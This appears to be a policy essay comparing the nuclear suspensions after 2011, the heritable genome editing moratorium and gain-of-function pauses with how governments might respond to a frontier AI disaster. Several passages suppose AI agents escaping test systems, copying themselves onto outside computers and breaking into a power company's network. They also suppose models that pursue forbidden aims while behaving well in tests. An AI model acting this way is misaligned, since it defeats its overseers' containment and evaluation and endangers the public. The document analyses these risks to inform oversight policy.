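China and Germany both announced temporary suspensions within a week of the accident. Germany's three-month suspension became permanent, whereas China eventually ended its own, which had no deadline. The official terms of a suspension are therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

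China had a fixed list of conditions for new approvals, and it had met them once the inspectors had reported and the State Council had adopted its plans. Germany also checked the safety of its reactors, but it asked too whether the country should accept the risk at all when it had alternatives, a question that inspections could not settle.

China also had a growing nuclear industry with a strong interest in resuming. Three state-owned companies controlled the country's nuclear plants, and the industry's factories depended on continuing orders. Germany's nuclear industry was shrinking, and the engineering company Siemens left the business in 2011. Italy had no operating plants to defend.

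The lack of a substitute is harder to judge. China got 79 percent of its electricity from coal in 2011 and was suffering from severe smog. The head of a low-carbon institute at Tsinghua University told Lan that nuclear power was "irreplaceable". But nuclear power supplied less than 2 percent of China's electricity, so the government was protecting its plans for nuclear power more than its existing supply. Skea and colleagues point out that Japan had a much greater need for nuclear power than Britain, which produced most of its own energy. Yet in 2012 Japan was planning to give up nuclear power, while Britain was planning to build new plants. Politicians' and voters' beliefs about the alternatives seem to have mattered more than how much energy the country imported.

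A government would probably have a powerful domestic frontier AI industry and would see no substitute for the technology. It is much less clear that it would have a checklist, and it might not even have approvals to suspend. China's State Council must approve every new reactor, but neither the United States nor China requires a company to get a licence before training a frontier model. A government could more easily hold back new public releases, but companies could then keep training their models and using them internally, much as Chinese engineers kept developing reactors in 2011.

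Whether officials could write a useful checklist would depend on what had gone wrong. If an AI agent had escaped from a poorly isolated test system, they could require developers to cut such systems off from the internet, limit which passwords agents can use, keep records of what agents do and let outsiders try to break the defences. Inspectors can check each measure, as they can check the height of a flood wall.

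A model that had deliberately pursued a forbidden aim would be much harder to deal with. Officials could list more tests, but passing them would not show that the fault was gone, because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere. The government would then have to decide how much risk to accept, as Germany did, and the suspension would have no clear end point.

AI inspectors would also have less time. A Chinese reactor takes about six years to build and then runs for decades, so the findings from the 2011 inspections still applied to the plants when the inspectors reported. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a nine-month inspection would produce findings about systems that companies had already retired. A government that feared falling behind a rival would have good reason to write a short checklist of tasks its companies could finish quickly,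 and to let them resume once they had promised to do the rest.

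## The call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing

In November 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. Within four months, prominent researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on making any more. Governments never adopted one, but eight years later no country explicitly permits the practice, and no births outside the original experiment are known. This is one of the most encouraging cases on record for people who expect a disaster in one country to restrain others, although most of the restraint predated the experiment.

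### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and then using them to start a pregnancy. The child carries the changes and can pass them on to descendants. Gene therapies already in use alter body cells, such as blood stem cells, so patients do not pass the changes on. Some countries that forbid heritable editing let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory, as long as nobody implants them.

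He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to produce children who could not catch HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to target CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter white blood cells. The cell repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), the team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two women gave birth to three babies, including the twins Lulu and Nana. To get around Chinese rules that barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, the team had healthy people take the blood tests in the couples' place, according to investigators quoted in *Making sense of it all*.

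The babies had little to gain from the editing. Wang and Yang (2019), who work on gene editing at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pointed out in *Gene-edited babies* that clinics could already help a father with HIV to have an uninfected child. The editing was also poor. The twins had mutations whose effects nobody had studied, rather than the natural CCR5 variant that protects some Europeans against many strains of HIV. Both of Nana's copies of the gene had changed, but Lulu kept one normal copy, so the edit could not have made her immune. CCR5 also has a normal role in the immune system, and mice without it are more vulnerable to several other viruses.

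The team also could not be sure how it had changed each embryo. Sometimes an edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. Embryologists can remove and test a few cells, but the rest may be unedited or carry unwanted mutations.

The scientist presented his data at an international summit in Hong Kong on November 28, so foreign governments did not have to work out for themselves what had happened. Some foreigners already knew. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, reports that at least half a dozen scientists knew he planned to implant edited embryos, or had already done so, and kept quiet at his request.

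China condemned the experiment almost at once. A vice minister of science said it had "blatantly violated" Chinese laws and regulations, and more than 100 Chinese scientists denounced it. He Jiankui's university fired him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that Chinese guidelines had prohibited heritable editing since 2003 but carried no specific criminal penalty.

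### The terms of the 2019 call

On March 13, 2019, the journal *Nature* published a call for a moratorium by 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries. They included Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts; Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two pioneers of CRISPR; and Wei Wensheng, a CRISPR researcher at Peking University. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), endorsed it in the same issue.

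Lander and the others asked governments to pledge not to allow any heritable editing for a fixed period, and suggested five years. The pledge would not have covered laboratory research on embryos or the editing of body cells, according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). Time reported that scientists had proposed a similar moratorium in 2015 but had asked only researchers to observe it.

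Once the five years were over, each country could make its own decision. Medical Xpress (2019) lists the steps a government would have to take before it allowed a particular use:

1. Give public notice of what it intends to do.
2. Evaluate the use openly, weighing the social and ethical issues as well as the medical ones.
3. Establish that a broad consensus in the country supports it.

The proposal set aside about two years for the debate, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. Nobody would have had the power to punish a government that broke its pledge. Lander told Cohen that the means of enforcement was "international opprobrium". The signatories opposed an international ban, which they considered too rigid and too hard to negotiate.

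### Objections to the word

Almost every scientist in the dispute agreed that nobody should make gene-edited babies yet. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had called He Jiankui's procedure irresponsible. But in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they also wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps from laboratory research to trials in patients. They thought heritable editing could become acceptable if researchers dealt with the risks and met further criteria, including a compelling medical need, strict independent oversight and the absence of reasonable alternatives.

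David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired the organising committee, saw no need for a moratorium on top of this and accused the signatories of reducing the issue to semantics. Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer, did not sign either. She told BioCentury that a moratorium would be "of indefinite length" and would offer no route to responsible use. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, thought that national laws already amounted to a global ban and worried that a formal moratorium could cost the field research money. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University expected a thorough investigation and suitable punishment to do more than a moratorium.

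BioCentury's *Talk less, do more* (2019) objected that a ban would not deter unprincipled scientists and that neither camp had a plan or money for determining what a safe edit would look like.

Doudna's complaint about length is weak, since the call proposed five years, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* pointed out. Lander conceded O'Neill's point that something like a moratorium already existed, but replied that scientists should admit it and move on to what came next. The real disagreement was about whether the only open question was how to proceed with heritable editing. Planning a pathway assumes that it will probably go ahead, whereas the moratorium left countries free to decide that it never should. Some campaigners thought even that too permissive and wanted a permanent, legally binding ban. By the first anniversary of He Jiankui's announcement, Doudna also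 wanted something firmer, writing in *CRISPR's unwanted anniversary* that moratoria were "no longer strong enough".

Researchers agreed almost unanimously that heritable genome editing should not go ahead yet, but they could not agree to ask governments for a formal moratorium. AI researchers do not even agree that AI development should wait.

### What governments did

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an 18-member committee on genome editing in December 2018. At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee proposed a registry of research, and one of its chairs told reporters that "a vague moratorium" was not the answer. In July, the WHO's director general went further and said that regulators everywhere should allow no more work on heritable editing until people had properly considered its implications. The committee's nonbinding final reports, published in 2021, proposed ethical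 principles and ways of overseeing the technology, including a channel for reporting illegal or unsafe experiments.

China changed its law the most. In May 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its new Civil Code. In December it made it a crime, under Article 336 of the criminal code, to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos in humans or animals. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls this a retrospective justification for jailing He Jiankui. China also created a national ethics committee for science and, in 2023, required ethical review for more kinds of research. Guidelines issued in July 2024 describe any clinical research on heritable editing as irresponsible and forbid it for now. But they also list the conditions under which China might reconsider, much as the summit organisers had done. Zou and colleagues read the guidelines'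 tone as more supportive of innovation than earlier Chinese policy.

Russia had a chance to become the next country where edited embryos were implanted. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to implant embryos with edits to CCR5. He later proposed editing embryos for deaf couples, to correct a gene that would otherwise make their children deaf, and argued that the parents should decide. Russian law was unclear, so a government eager to overtake China and the West could have let him try. The health ministry instead called such work premature, in line with the WHO. Zou and colleagues report that Rebrikov never received approval and has not carried out the experiment.

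South Africa briefly seemed to be moving in the other direction. Its research ethics guidelines of May 2024 contained a section on heritable editing that was more encouraging than any other country's. After scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The council says neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act ever authorised the practice as a treatment. At a national meeting in October 2026, law professor Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should extend to heritable editing, but the meeting reached no decision.

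### Bans older than the experiment

Many countries had prohibited heritable editing long before He Jiankui attempted it. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, published in 2014, describes a survey of 14 countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells. Thirteen of them prohibited genetic changes that a child could inherit, and the fourteenth, the United States, restricted them in other ways. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* summarises a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned heritable editing in legislation and four, including China and Japan, banned it in guidelines.

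The fullest count of national policies is a 2020 survey of 106 countries by the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who also signed the 2019 call, and her colleagues. They found relevant policy documents in 96 countries, of which 70 clearly prohibited heritable editing and none permitted it. Only 19 countries prohibited laboratory research, while 11 allowed it and 56 had no clear policy.

The 2020 count alone cannot show which rules were reactions to the Chinese babies, but *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that most of the laws do not mention gene editing, because legislators wrote them before the technology existed. A regional treaty, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, also forbids interventions intended to change the genes of a person's descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it, but the United States, China, Russia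 and Britain have not.

| Country | Position before November 2018 | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prohibited under its embryology act | Nothing |
| United States | Congress barred the drug regulator, the FDA, from considering trials | Nothing |
| China | Prohibited in guidelines | A crime since the criminal code amendment of December 2020 |
| Japan | Prohibited in guidelines | A crime under a law of July 2026 |
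| Russia | Unclear | No new ban, but no approval for Rebrikov |
| South Africa | Disputed | Encouraging guidelines in 2024, withdrawn in 2025 |

The American prohibition is weaker than it looks because it is a condition on the FDA's budget that Congress has to renew every year. Congress first adopted it in 2015, so it was not a response to He Jiankui's experiment.

Japan is the best test of whether a foreign scandal can produce a law, and the answer is not very clear. The scandal put a law on the agenda, but parliament passed it more than seven years later and for a different reason. An expert panel called for discussion of legislation in 2019, after the Chinese twins were born, but the government did not legislate because nobody in Japan was using the technique on patients. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025), the government took the matter up again because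 of progress in making eggs and sperm from stem cells. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that a joint panel concluded that guidelines needed the force of law to be effective. Parliament passed the ban on July 17, 2026. Anyone who implants an edited embryo faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

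He Jiankui's experiment led two important countries to stiffen their penalties and probably made regulators elsewhere less willing to grant exceptions, but it did not persuade any major government to stop anything it had been doing.

### Start-ups and the 2025 call

The five-year moratorium proposed in 2019 would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, one of the three, published the joint statement (ISCT, 2025) and cited the lack of evidence that heritable editing is safe, the small number of families who would need it and the lack of ethical agreement. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on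 genome editing of the human germline* reports that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

The companies behind this call make their money by treating patients' body cells. A second scandal over edited babies could damage their business, while a ban on making such babies would cost them almost nothing.

Other companies have different interests because they work on embryo editing. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up led by Cathy Tie, is developing ways to repair disease-causing genes in embryos and hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Preventive, a San Francisco company, is also studying embryo editing. The gene-therapy organisations repeated their call in November 2025 in response to what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*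 (2025) describes as commercial efforts to normalise the practice.

The technology has also improved. In June 2026 scientists reported experiments on human embryos with base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA and is often more precise than the original CRISPR. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes this work as a step that may make engineered embryos possible. The method still created some mutations while fixing others, according to a report that ISCT lists.

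*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years. In October two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). A company that cannot run a trial in the United States could look for a country whose law is vague. Some ethicists already regard He Jiankui's work, in which foreigners took part, as "ethical dumping", the practice of moving experiments to places with looser rules. The restraint has lasted eight years, but for most of that time nobody had much money at stake in ending it.

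### Why restraint is harder for frontier AI

A government that forbids heritable editing gives up very little. Couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so only a few families would need an edit. Nobody knows which combination of genes to change to make a child more intelligent, and a country that tried would wait about twenty years to see the result. Russia could turn Rebrikov down without worrying that another country would use the technique to dominate it. Frontier AI, by contrast, offers commercial and military advantages within months, and both Washington and Beijing believe that getting there first matters. If scientists learned how to raise intelligence reliably by editing embryos, governments might find the ban on heritable editing much harder to keep too.

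Governments had little to gain from heritable genome editing, so they also had little need to check on each other. He Jiankui worked in secret for more than two years, and another scientist could do the same today. Americans can tolerate that possibility in China because a few secretly edited children would not threaten the United States, but they would find a secret AI training run there harder to tolerate.

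The bans also cover only the last step. Scientists in China, Britain and the United States may still edit embryos in the laboratory, and companies everywhere may sell treatments that edit body cells, which is where most of the money is. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing certain models. Such a ban would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping during a test.

The attitude of the country where the disaster happens also matters. China jailed He Jiankui and made clear to other governments that it wanted the practice stopped. It could do so easily, because he was one scientist acting against official guidelines, and China's large gene-therapy industry did not depend on him. If a leading American AI company caused a disaster, the US government might punish the company, but it would be much less likely to condemn frontier AI development, which it regards as a national asset.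 Beijing would then see that the US had punished one company but was still racing to develop frontier AI.

Most governments had already banned heritable editing before November 2018, so it stayed illegal even where regulators did nothing. Frontier AI training would stay legal after a disaster unless regulators acted. Scientific uncertainty therefore keeps heritable editing banned but allows AI development to continue. Nobody can show that an edited embryo is safe, because checking every cell would destroy it. Nobody can show by testing that a frontier model is safe either, but its developer may carry on until somebody proves that it is dangerous.

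## COVID-19's disputed origin and the missing halt on gain-of-function research

Foreign governments knew what He Jiankui had done because he presented his data at a public meeting. They still disagree about how COVID-19 began, although the pandemic killed at least 20 million people, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). If it started with an accident in a Chinese laboratory, that was by far the deadliest accident any technology has caused. A rival government can learn from such a disaster only if it first accepts the finding of what caused it and who was responsible.

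Much of the suspicion falls on gain-of-function research, which alters a virus or other germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Scientists do it to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Laboratories in the United States, Europe, Japan and China have done such work. The United States has stopped paying for the most dangerous kinds, but governments have not agreed on any international limit.

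### Two accounts of the origin

Most virologists think the COVID-19 virus passed to people from an animal, as the SARS virus did in southern China in 2002. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at, visited or lived near the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. The market sold live wild mammals that can catch the virus, and swabs from some stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and those animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and investigators never fully traced the animals to the farms and traders that supplied them. The virus's closest known relatives, found in bats in China and Laos, are too different to be its direct source. The outbreak may also have begun elsewhere and then spread at the market.

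The other account starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre of research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 the institute joined American partners in a grant proposal that included adding furin cleavage sites to such viruses. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus enter human cells. The COVID-19 virus has one, unlike its closest known relatives. However, a US defence agency turned the proposal down, other coronaviruses have evolved these sites naturally, and nobody has shown that the institute had the virus or its immediate ancestor before the outbreak.

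A laboratory accident need not have involved gain-of-function research. A scientist could have caught an unmodified virus while collecting samples from bats or growing the virus in the laboratory. In May 2020 analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California gave equal weight to three scenarios: natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of a modified one. Only the last would count directly against gain-of-function research. The assessment stayed secret until June 2026, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*.

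### What official bodies concluded

| Date | Body | Favoured origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Joint WHO–China mission | An animal, with a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" | None given |
| 2021 | Four US intelligence agencies | An animal | Low |
| 2021 | One US agency, the FBI | A laboratory accident | Moderate |
| February 2023 | US Department of Energy | A laboratory accident | Low |
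| January 2025 | CIA | A research-related accident | Low |
| March 2025, when the press reported a finding from 2020 | Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND | A laboratory accident | 80 to 95 percent |
| April 2025 | Chinese government | Frozen goods from abroad | Treats its own part of the search as finished |
| June 2025 | WHO's advisory group | An animal, though it could not rule out an accident | Inconclusive |
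| June 2026 | Office of the US Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | A laboratory accident | States it as a fact |

In American intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the information is thin, doubtful or fragmentary. The CIA had been undecided, and officials said it came to favour an accident after re-examining existing reports, not because of a new discovery. More agencies therefore favoured an accident, but outsiders had no decisive new evidence to examine.

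WHO's advisory group of 27 scientists came closest to a neutral inquiry. It found that the available evidence best supported an animal origin and did not support deliberate manipulation of the virus. But the group had no original raw data from any source. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan and information on safety at the city's laboratories, and China had shared none of it (WHO, 2025). The United States refused to share the data behind its intelligence reports. Germany replied that it was still preparing its own.

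The group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth scientist asked the same and resigned. Twenty-three of the original members later repeated in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, that the virus's origin could not be known for certain without more information.

Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response to the pandemic in 2020, told IPS that Chinese openness would have made it possible to "pinpoint what happened". Openness would certainly have helped, since laboratory records could have shown which viruses the institute held. But full access might have cleared the laboratory without proving how the virus reached people, because scientists have often failed to find the animal source of an outbreak even when nobody was hiding anything.

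### How governments shifted the blame

China's 2025 white paper puts the source of the virus outside the country and proposes investigating laboratories elsewhere. WHO's experts disagree that the investigation in China is finished and have seen no new evidence that frozen food brought the virus into the country.

The American government has become just as certain that the pandemic began with a lab accident in Wuhan. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents this as the true origin, and President Trump told the United Nations that September that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the pandemic. This account is awkward for Washington because American grants paid for some of the coronavirus research in Wuhan. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* blames Anthony Fauci, who headed the government's infectious disease institute under several presidents and clashed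 with Trump. It accuses him of manipulating intelligence assessments. Fauci has denied covering up the virus's origin.

Even U.S. Right to Know, which has spent years pressing for evidence about a possible leak, points out that the documents ODNI released show less than ODNI alleged in its press release. In the emails, analysts debate both theories, and one urges "a very high threshold" before anyone concludes that the virus came from gain-of-function research. A CIA officer had told senators in May 2026 that managers repeatedly altered or buried findings that favoured a leak, but acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater".

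Germany's government kept the BND's finding secret for about five years. Publishing it would have meant a quarrel with China, one of Germany's largest trading partners, over a conclusion that the government could not prove.

These governments had different interests, but none gave outsiders the evidence to check its account. A third country deciding whether to restrict its own laboratories could not tell whether Beijing or Washington was right, and could easily choose the account that suited it.

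### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

Gain-of-function research has stopped twice before, neither time because of a pandemic. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. An American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details that could help someone repeat the experiments.

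In January 2012, amid the outcry, 39 flu researchers from countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and China announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause while governments reviewed their rules. The journals published both papers in full that spring and summer. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks and that several governments had finished their reviews. Scientists who depended on American funding had to wait another month for the US government's new funding rules.

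In this case, scientists in competing countries stopped voluntarily, without a disaster. Nobody disputed the facts, because the researchers had described their own experiments. Few laboratories did the work, and most of their leaders knew each other. But those leaders could also decide when to start again, and they waited only a year.

In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and the agency admitted that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists who already had such funding to pause their experiments voluntarily.

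These accidents mattered because they happened in some of America's best laboratories, so officials could not blame foreign carelessness. None of them involved gain-of-function research or killed anyone.

The pause first affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency soon let ten of them continue. In 2016 it decided that an American-funded coronavirus project involving the Wuhan institute fell outside the pause. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of proposed experiments. The panel later approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Other countries did not join the pause.

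### What governments have restricted since the pandemic

In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern". He also suspended funding for it everywhere else until officials had written a new policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the government suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

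The policy followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results. These include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, helping it to infect new hosts or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The earlier rules focused on a narrower set of dangerous germs. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden results can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

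The prohibition has no end date, so for federally funded research it is a halt. It still leaves considerable room for the work to continue:

- It does not cover private money. The policy itself acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law.
- It allows scientists to design dangerous germs on a computer, unless a country or institution of concern is involved.
- A new review body can approve borderline projects if it decides that they do not meet the definition.

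The definition is so vague that nobody knows yet how much research the policy will stop. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks it could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. The government has also restricted research other than gain-of-function work. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

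China tightened its rules too, but did not ban the research. Its biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, requires organisations to register or get approval for medium- or high-risk biotechnology research. Chinese scientists have kept studying bat coronaviruses, and in February 2025 a team including Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan institute described a new one that can infect human cells. Britain still judges experiments individually and requires laboratories to get official consent for the riskiest genetic modification work.

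Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It is meant to improve disease surveillance and give poorer countries a fairer share of vaccines and drugs. Governments that join are expected to strengthen laboratory safety so that germs do not escape, but the agreement does not ban any kind of experiment or create inspectors. Governments could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous germs, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, which has left WHO, did not take part.

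The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins made as weapons, but it allows gain-of-function research for peaceful purposes and has no inspectors.

The conditions on American funding are therefore the closest thing to an international restriction. Foreign laboratories must follow American safety standards to receive the money, and laboratories in countries of concern cannot receive it. HHS, the US health department, has encouraged other governments to join in ending dangerous gain-of-function research, but a Chinese laboratory with Chinese funding can ignore the request.

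### Would a proven laboratory origin have produced a halt?

The American policy is evidence that a government can stop a line of research after a disaster in a rival country if it believes the research was to blame, even without proof. But the funding suspension came more than five years after the outbreak, under a president who had long blamed China and mistrusted the scientists involved. Proof might have persuaded an earlier administration to act, and it would have given governments in Europe and Asia a reason to follow. The 2014 pause also suggests that American officials might have reacted strongly to proof, since it followed accidents that killed nobody.

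A SARS leak in 2004 suggests that governments may not halt research even when the source of an outbreak is clear. That spring, two researchers at a government virology institute in Beijing caught SARS in separate laboratory infections. The virus spread to seven other people and killed one of them, the mother of one of the researchers. Chinese investigators blamed the laboratory, senior officials lost their posts, and the government issued national rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Governments chose better safety over a halt, and China and other countries continued to study SARS viruses. However, the outbreak was tiny compared with COVID-19.

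Proof that research caused the pandemic would also have had to show that gain-of-function work was responsible. If a scientist had caught a natural virus from a bat, the obvious remedy would have been better protective equipment or an end to collecting such viruses. Even if the virus had been engineered, foreign officials could have blamed poor safety in Wuhan, where scientists did some coronavirus work with less protection than many foreign colleagues thought necessary. The American Society for Microbiology already makes a similar argument. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the new policy was a step towards bringing the rest of the world up to America's high standards, but that in the United States the government should invest in safe facilities instead of prohibiting research.

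Public health would have given defenders of the research a stronger argument against a halt than national pride. They say that the ferret experiments showed which mutations to look for in wild bird flu, and that similar work helps scientists test vaccines and drugs against viruses that have not yet emerged. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that the policy's limits could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. A pandemic, even one caused by a laboratory, makes that warning more persuasive because voters want protection from the next one.

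Critics reply that knowing the mutations has prevented few outbreaks, if any, and that safer methods, such as studying virus fragments that cannot reproduce, can answer many of the same questions. They may be right about the most dangerous experiments. But a health ministry that accepted proof of a leak could still side with the research's defenders, and a defence ministry might want to study the germs a rival could use.

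If COVID-19 had been proven to come from an engineered virus that escaped a laboratory, several democracies would probably have stopped funding the riskiest experiments, and governments might have agreed on common safety rules for laboratories. A worldwide halt seems much less likely, because China would have had to admit responsibility for millions of deaths and every government would have had to trust that others were not continuing in secret.

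### What could prove the cause of an AI disaster

An AI system can leave a much more detailed record than a virus, provided that somebody has switched on the recording and kept the results. A good set of logs could show the instructions a model received, the commands it then ran and the exact time of each step. Investigators would need several kinds of record, from different holders:

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
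|---|---|---|
| Instructions, outputs and commands | What people asked for and what the model did | The developer or the company running the model |
| Network and server logs | Which machines took part, and when | Victims, cloud companies and internet providers |
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Whether the same model does the same thing in a rerun | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
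| Training records | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | The developer |

The developer holds most of this evidence and has the strongest reason to hide or edit it, as the Wuhan laboratories had with their own records. Its government could order it to preserve it all, but might also want to avoid blame. If criminals had run an open-weight model on their own computers, they could have deleted the logs or never kept any. An AI-assisted pandemic would be even harder to trace, because investigators might not know that an AI system was involved.

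A rival government would have good reason to doubt whatever it received, since logs are text files that a competent engineer can rewrite. Developers could reduce this problem by regularly giving an outside body a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprints matched after a disaster, the rival would know that nobody had edited the logs since the fingerprints were deposited, but the developer could still have failed to record everything or run a second system without logs.

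A rerun of the accident would be more convincing than a document. Investigators could load the saved model, recreate the situation and see what the model does. They would need many trials, because the model can behave differently each time, and they would have to rebuild websites and other systems that had since changed. The rival would also want proof that this was the model involved in the accident. Its experts could check by examining the weights, but no leading developer would willingly give a rival government a copy of its best model. The two sides could instead use a sealed computer in a third country, if they had already agreed on one.

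Even honest and complete logs might not settle the cause. Suppose they showed a model copying passwords and breaking into a power company's network. An official who wanted to protect the technology could say that engineers had given the model careless instructions, while one who feared it could say that the model had pursued an aim of its own. The model's written reasoning might help to decide between these explanations, but such reasoning does not always reveal what led to an action. The furin cleavage site has caused the same difficulty in the COVID-19 dispute, because both sides can see it in the virus's genome but disagree about how it got there.

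The government hit by the disaster could also blame its rival. If an American model attacked American power stations, officials in Washington might suspect that Chinese hackers had stolen or tampered with it, and Beijing would then be unwilling to learn from the accident. If Chinese spies had been watching the developer's computers, Beijing might know better than most Americans what had gone wrong. It could use that knowledge to check its own models, but it could not publish the evidence without exposing its spies, much as American agencies kept their data on Wuhan from WHO.

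A rival government would be most persuaded by evidence it could collect itself. Sweden's own instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl, so it did not need to trust the Soviet Union's account. Similarly, if an AI model escaped and copied itself onto computers in China, Chinese investigators could run and study it. If the model never left its developer's data centre, they would have only the developer's statements and whatever their spies could find.

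## What race models say a rival's accident does to incentives

Even if a rival government accepts that its own AI systems could fail in the same way, its decision whether to halt depends partly on what the country that had the disaster does next. Economists and political scientists study such choices with race models, mathematical games in which competitors trade off speed against safety.

Two recent models have nearly opposite results. In one, a warning shot does almost nothing to slow the race. In the other, if the danger is high enough, each competitor does better by slowing down, so the race cannot continue. Both assume that competitors calculate their own gains and losses and expect their rivals to do the same. Real governments may act differently out of fear or pride.

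### Cutting safety to win

The best-known race model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system first. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team raises its score by giving up safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would ruin everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 exposes all the teams to a 30 percent risk.

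Each team also feels some "enmity" towards the others, ranging from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins as long as the system is safe, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer than that, the other team would do better by reducing its own safety to overtake. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1.

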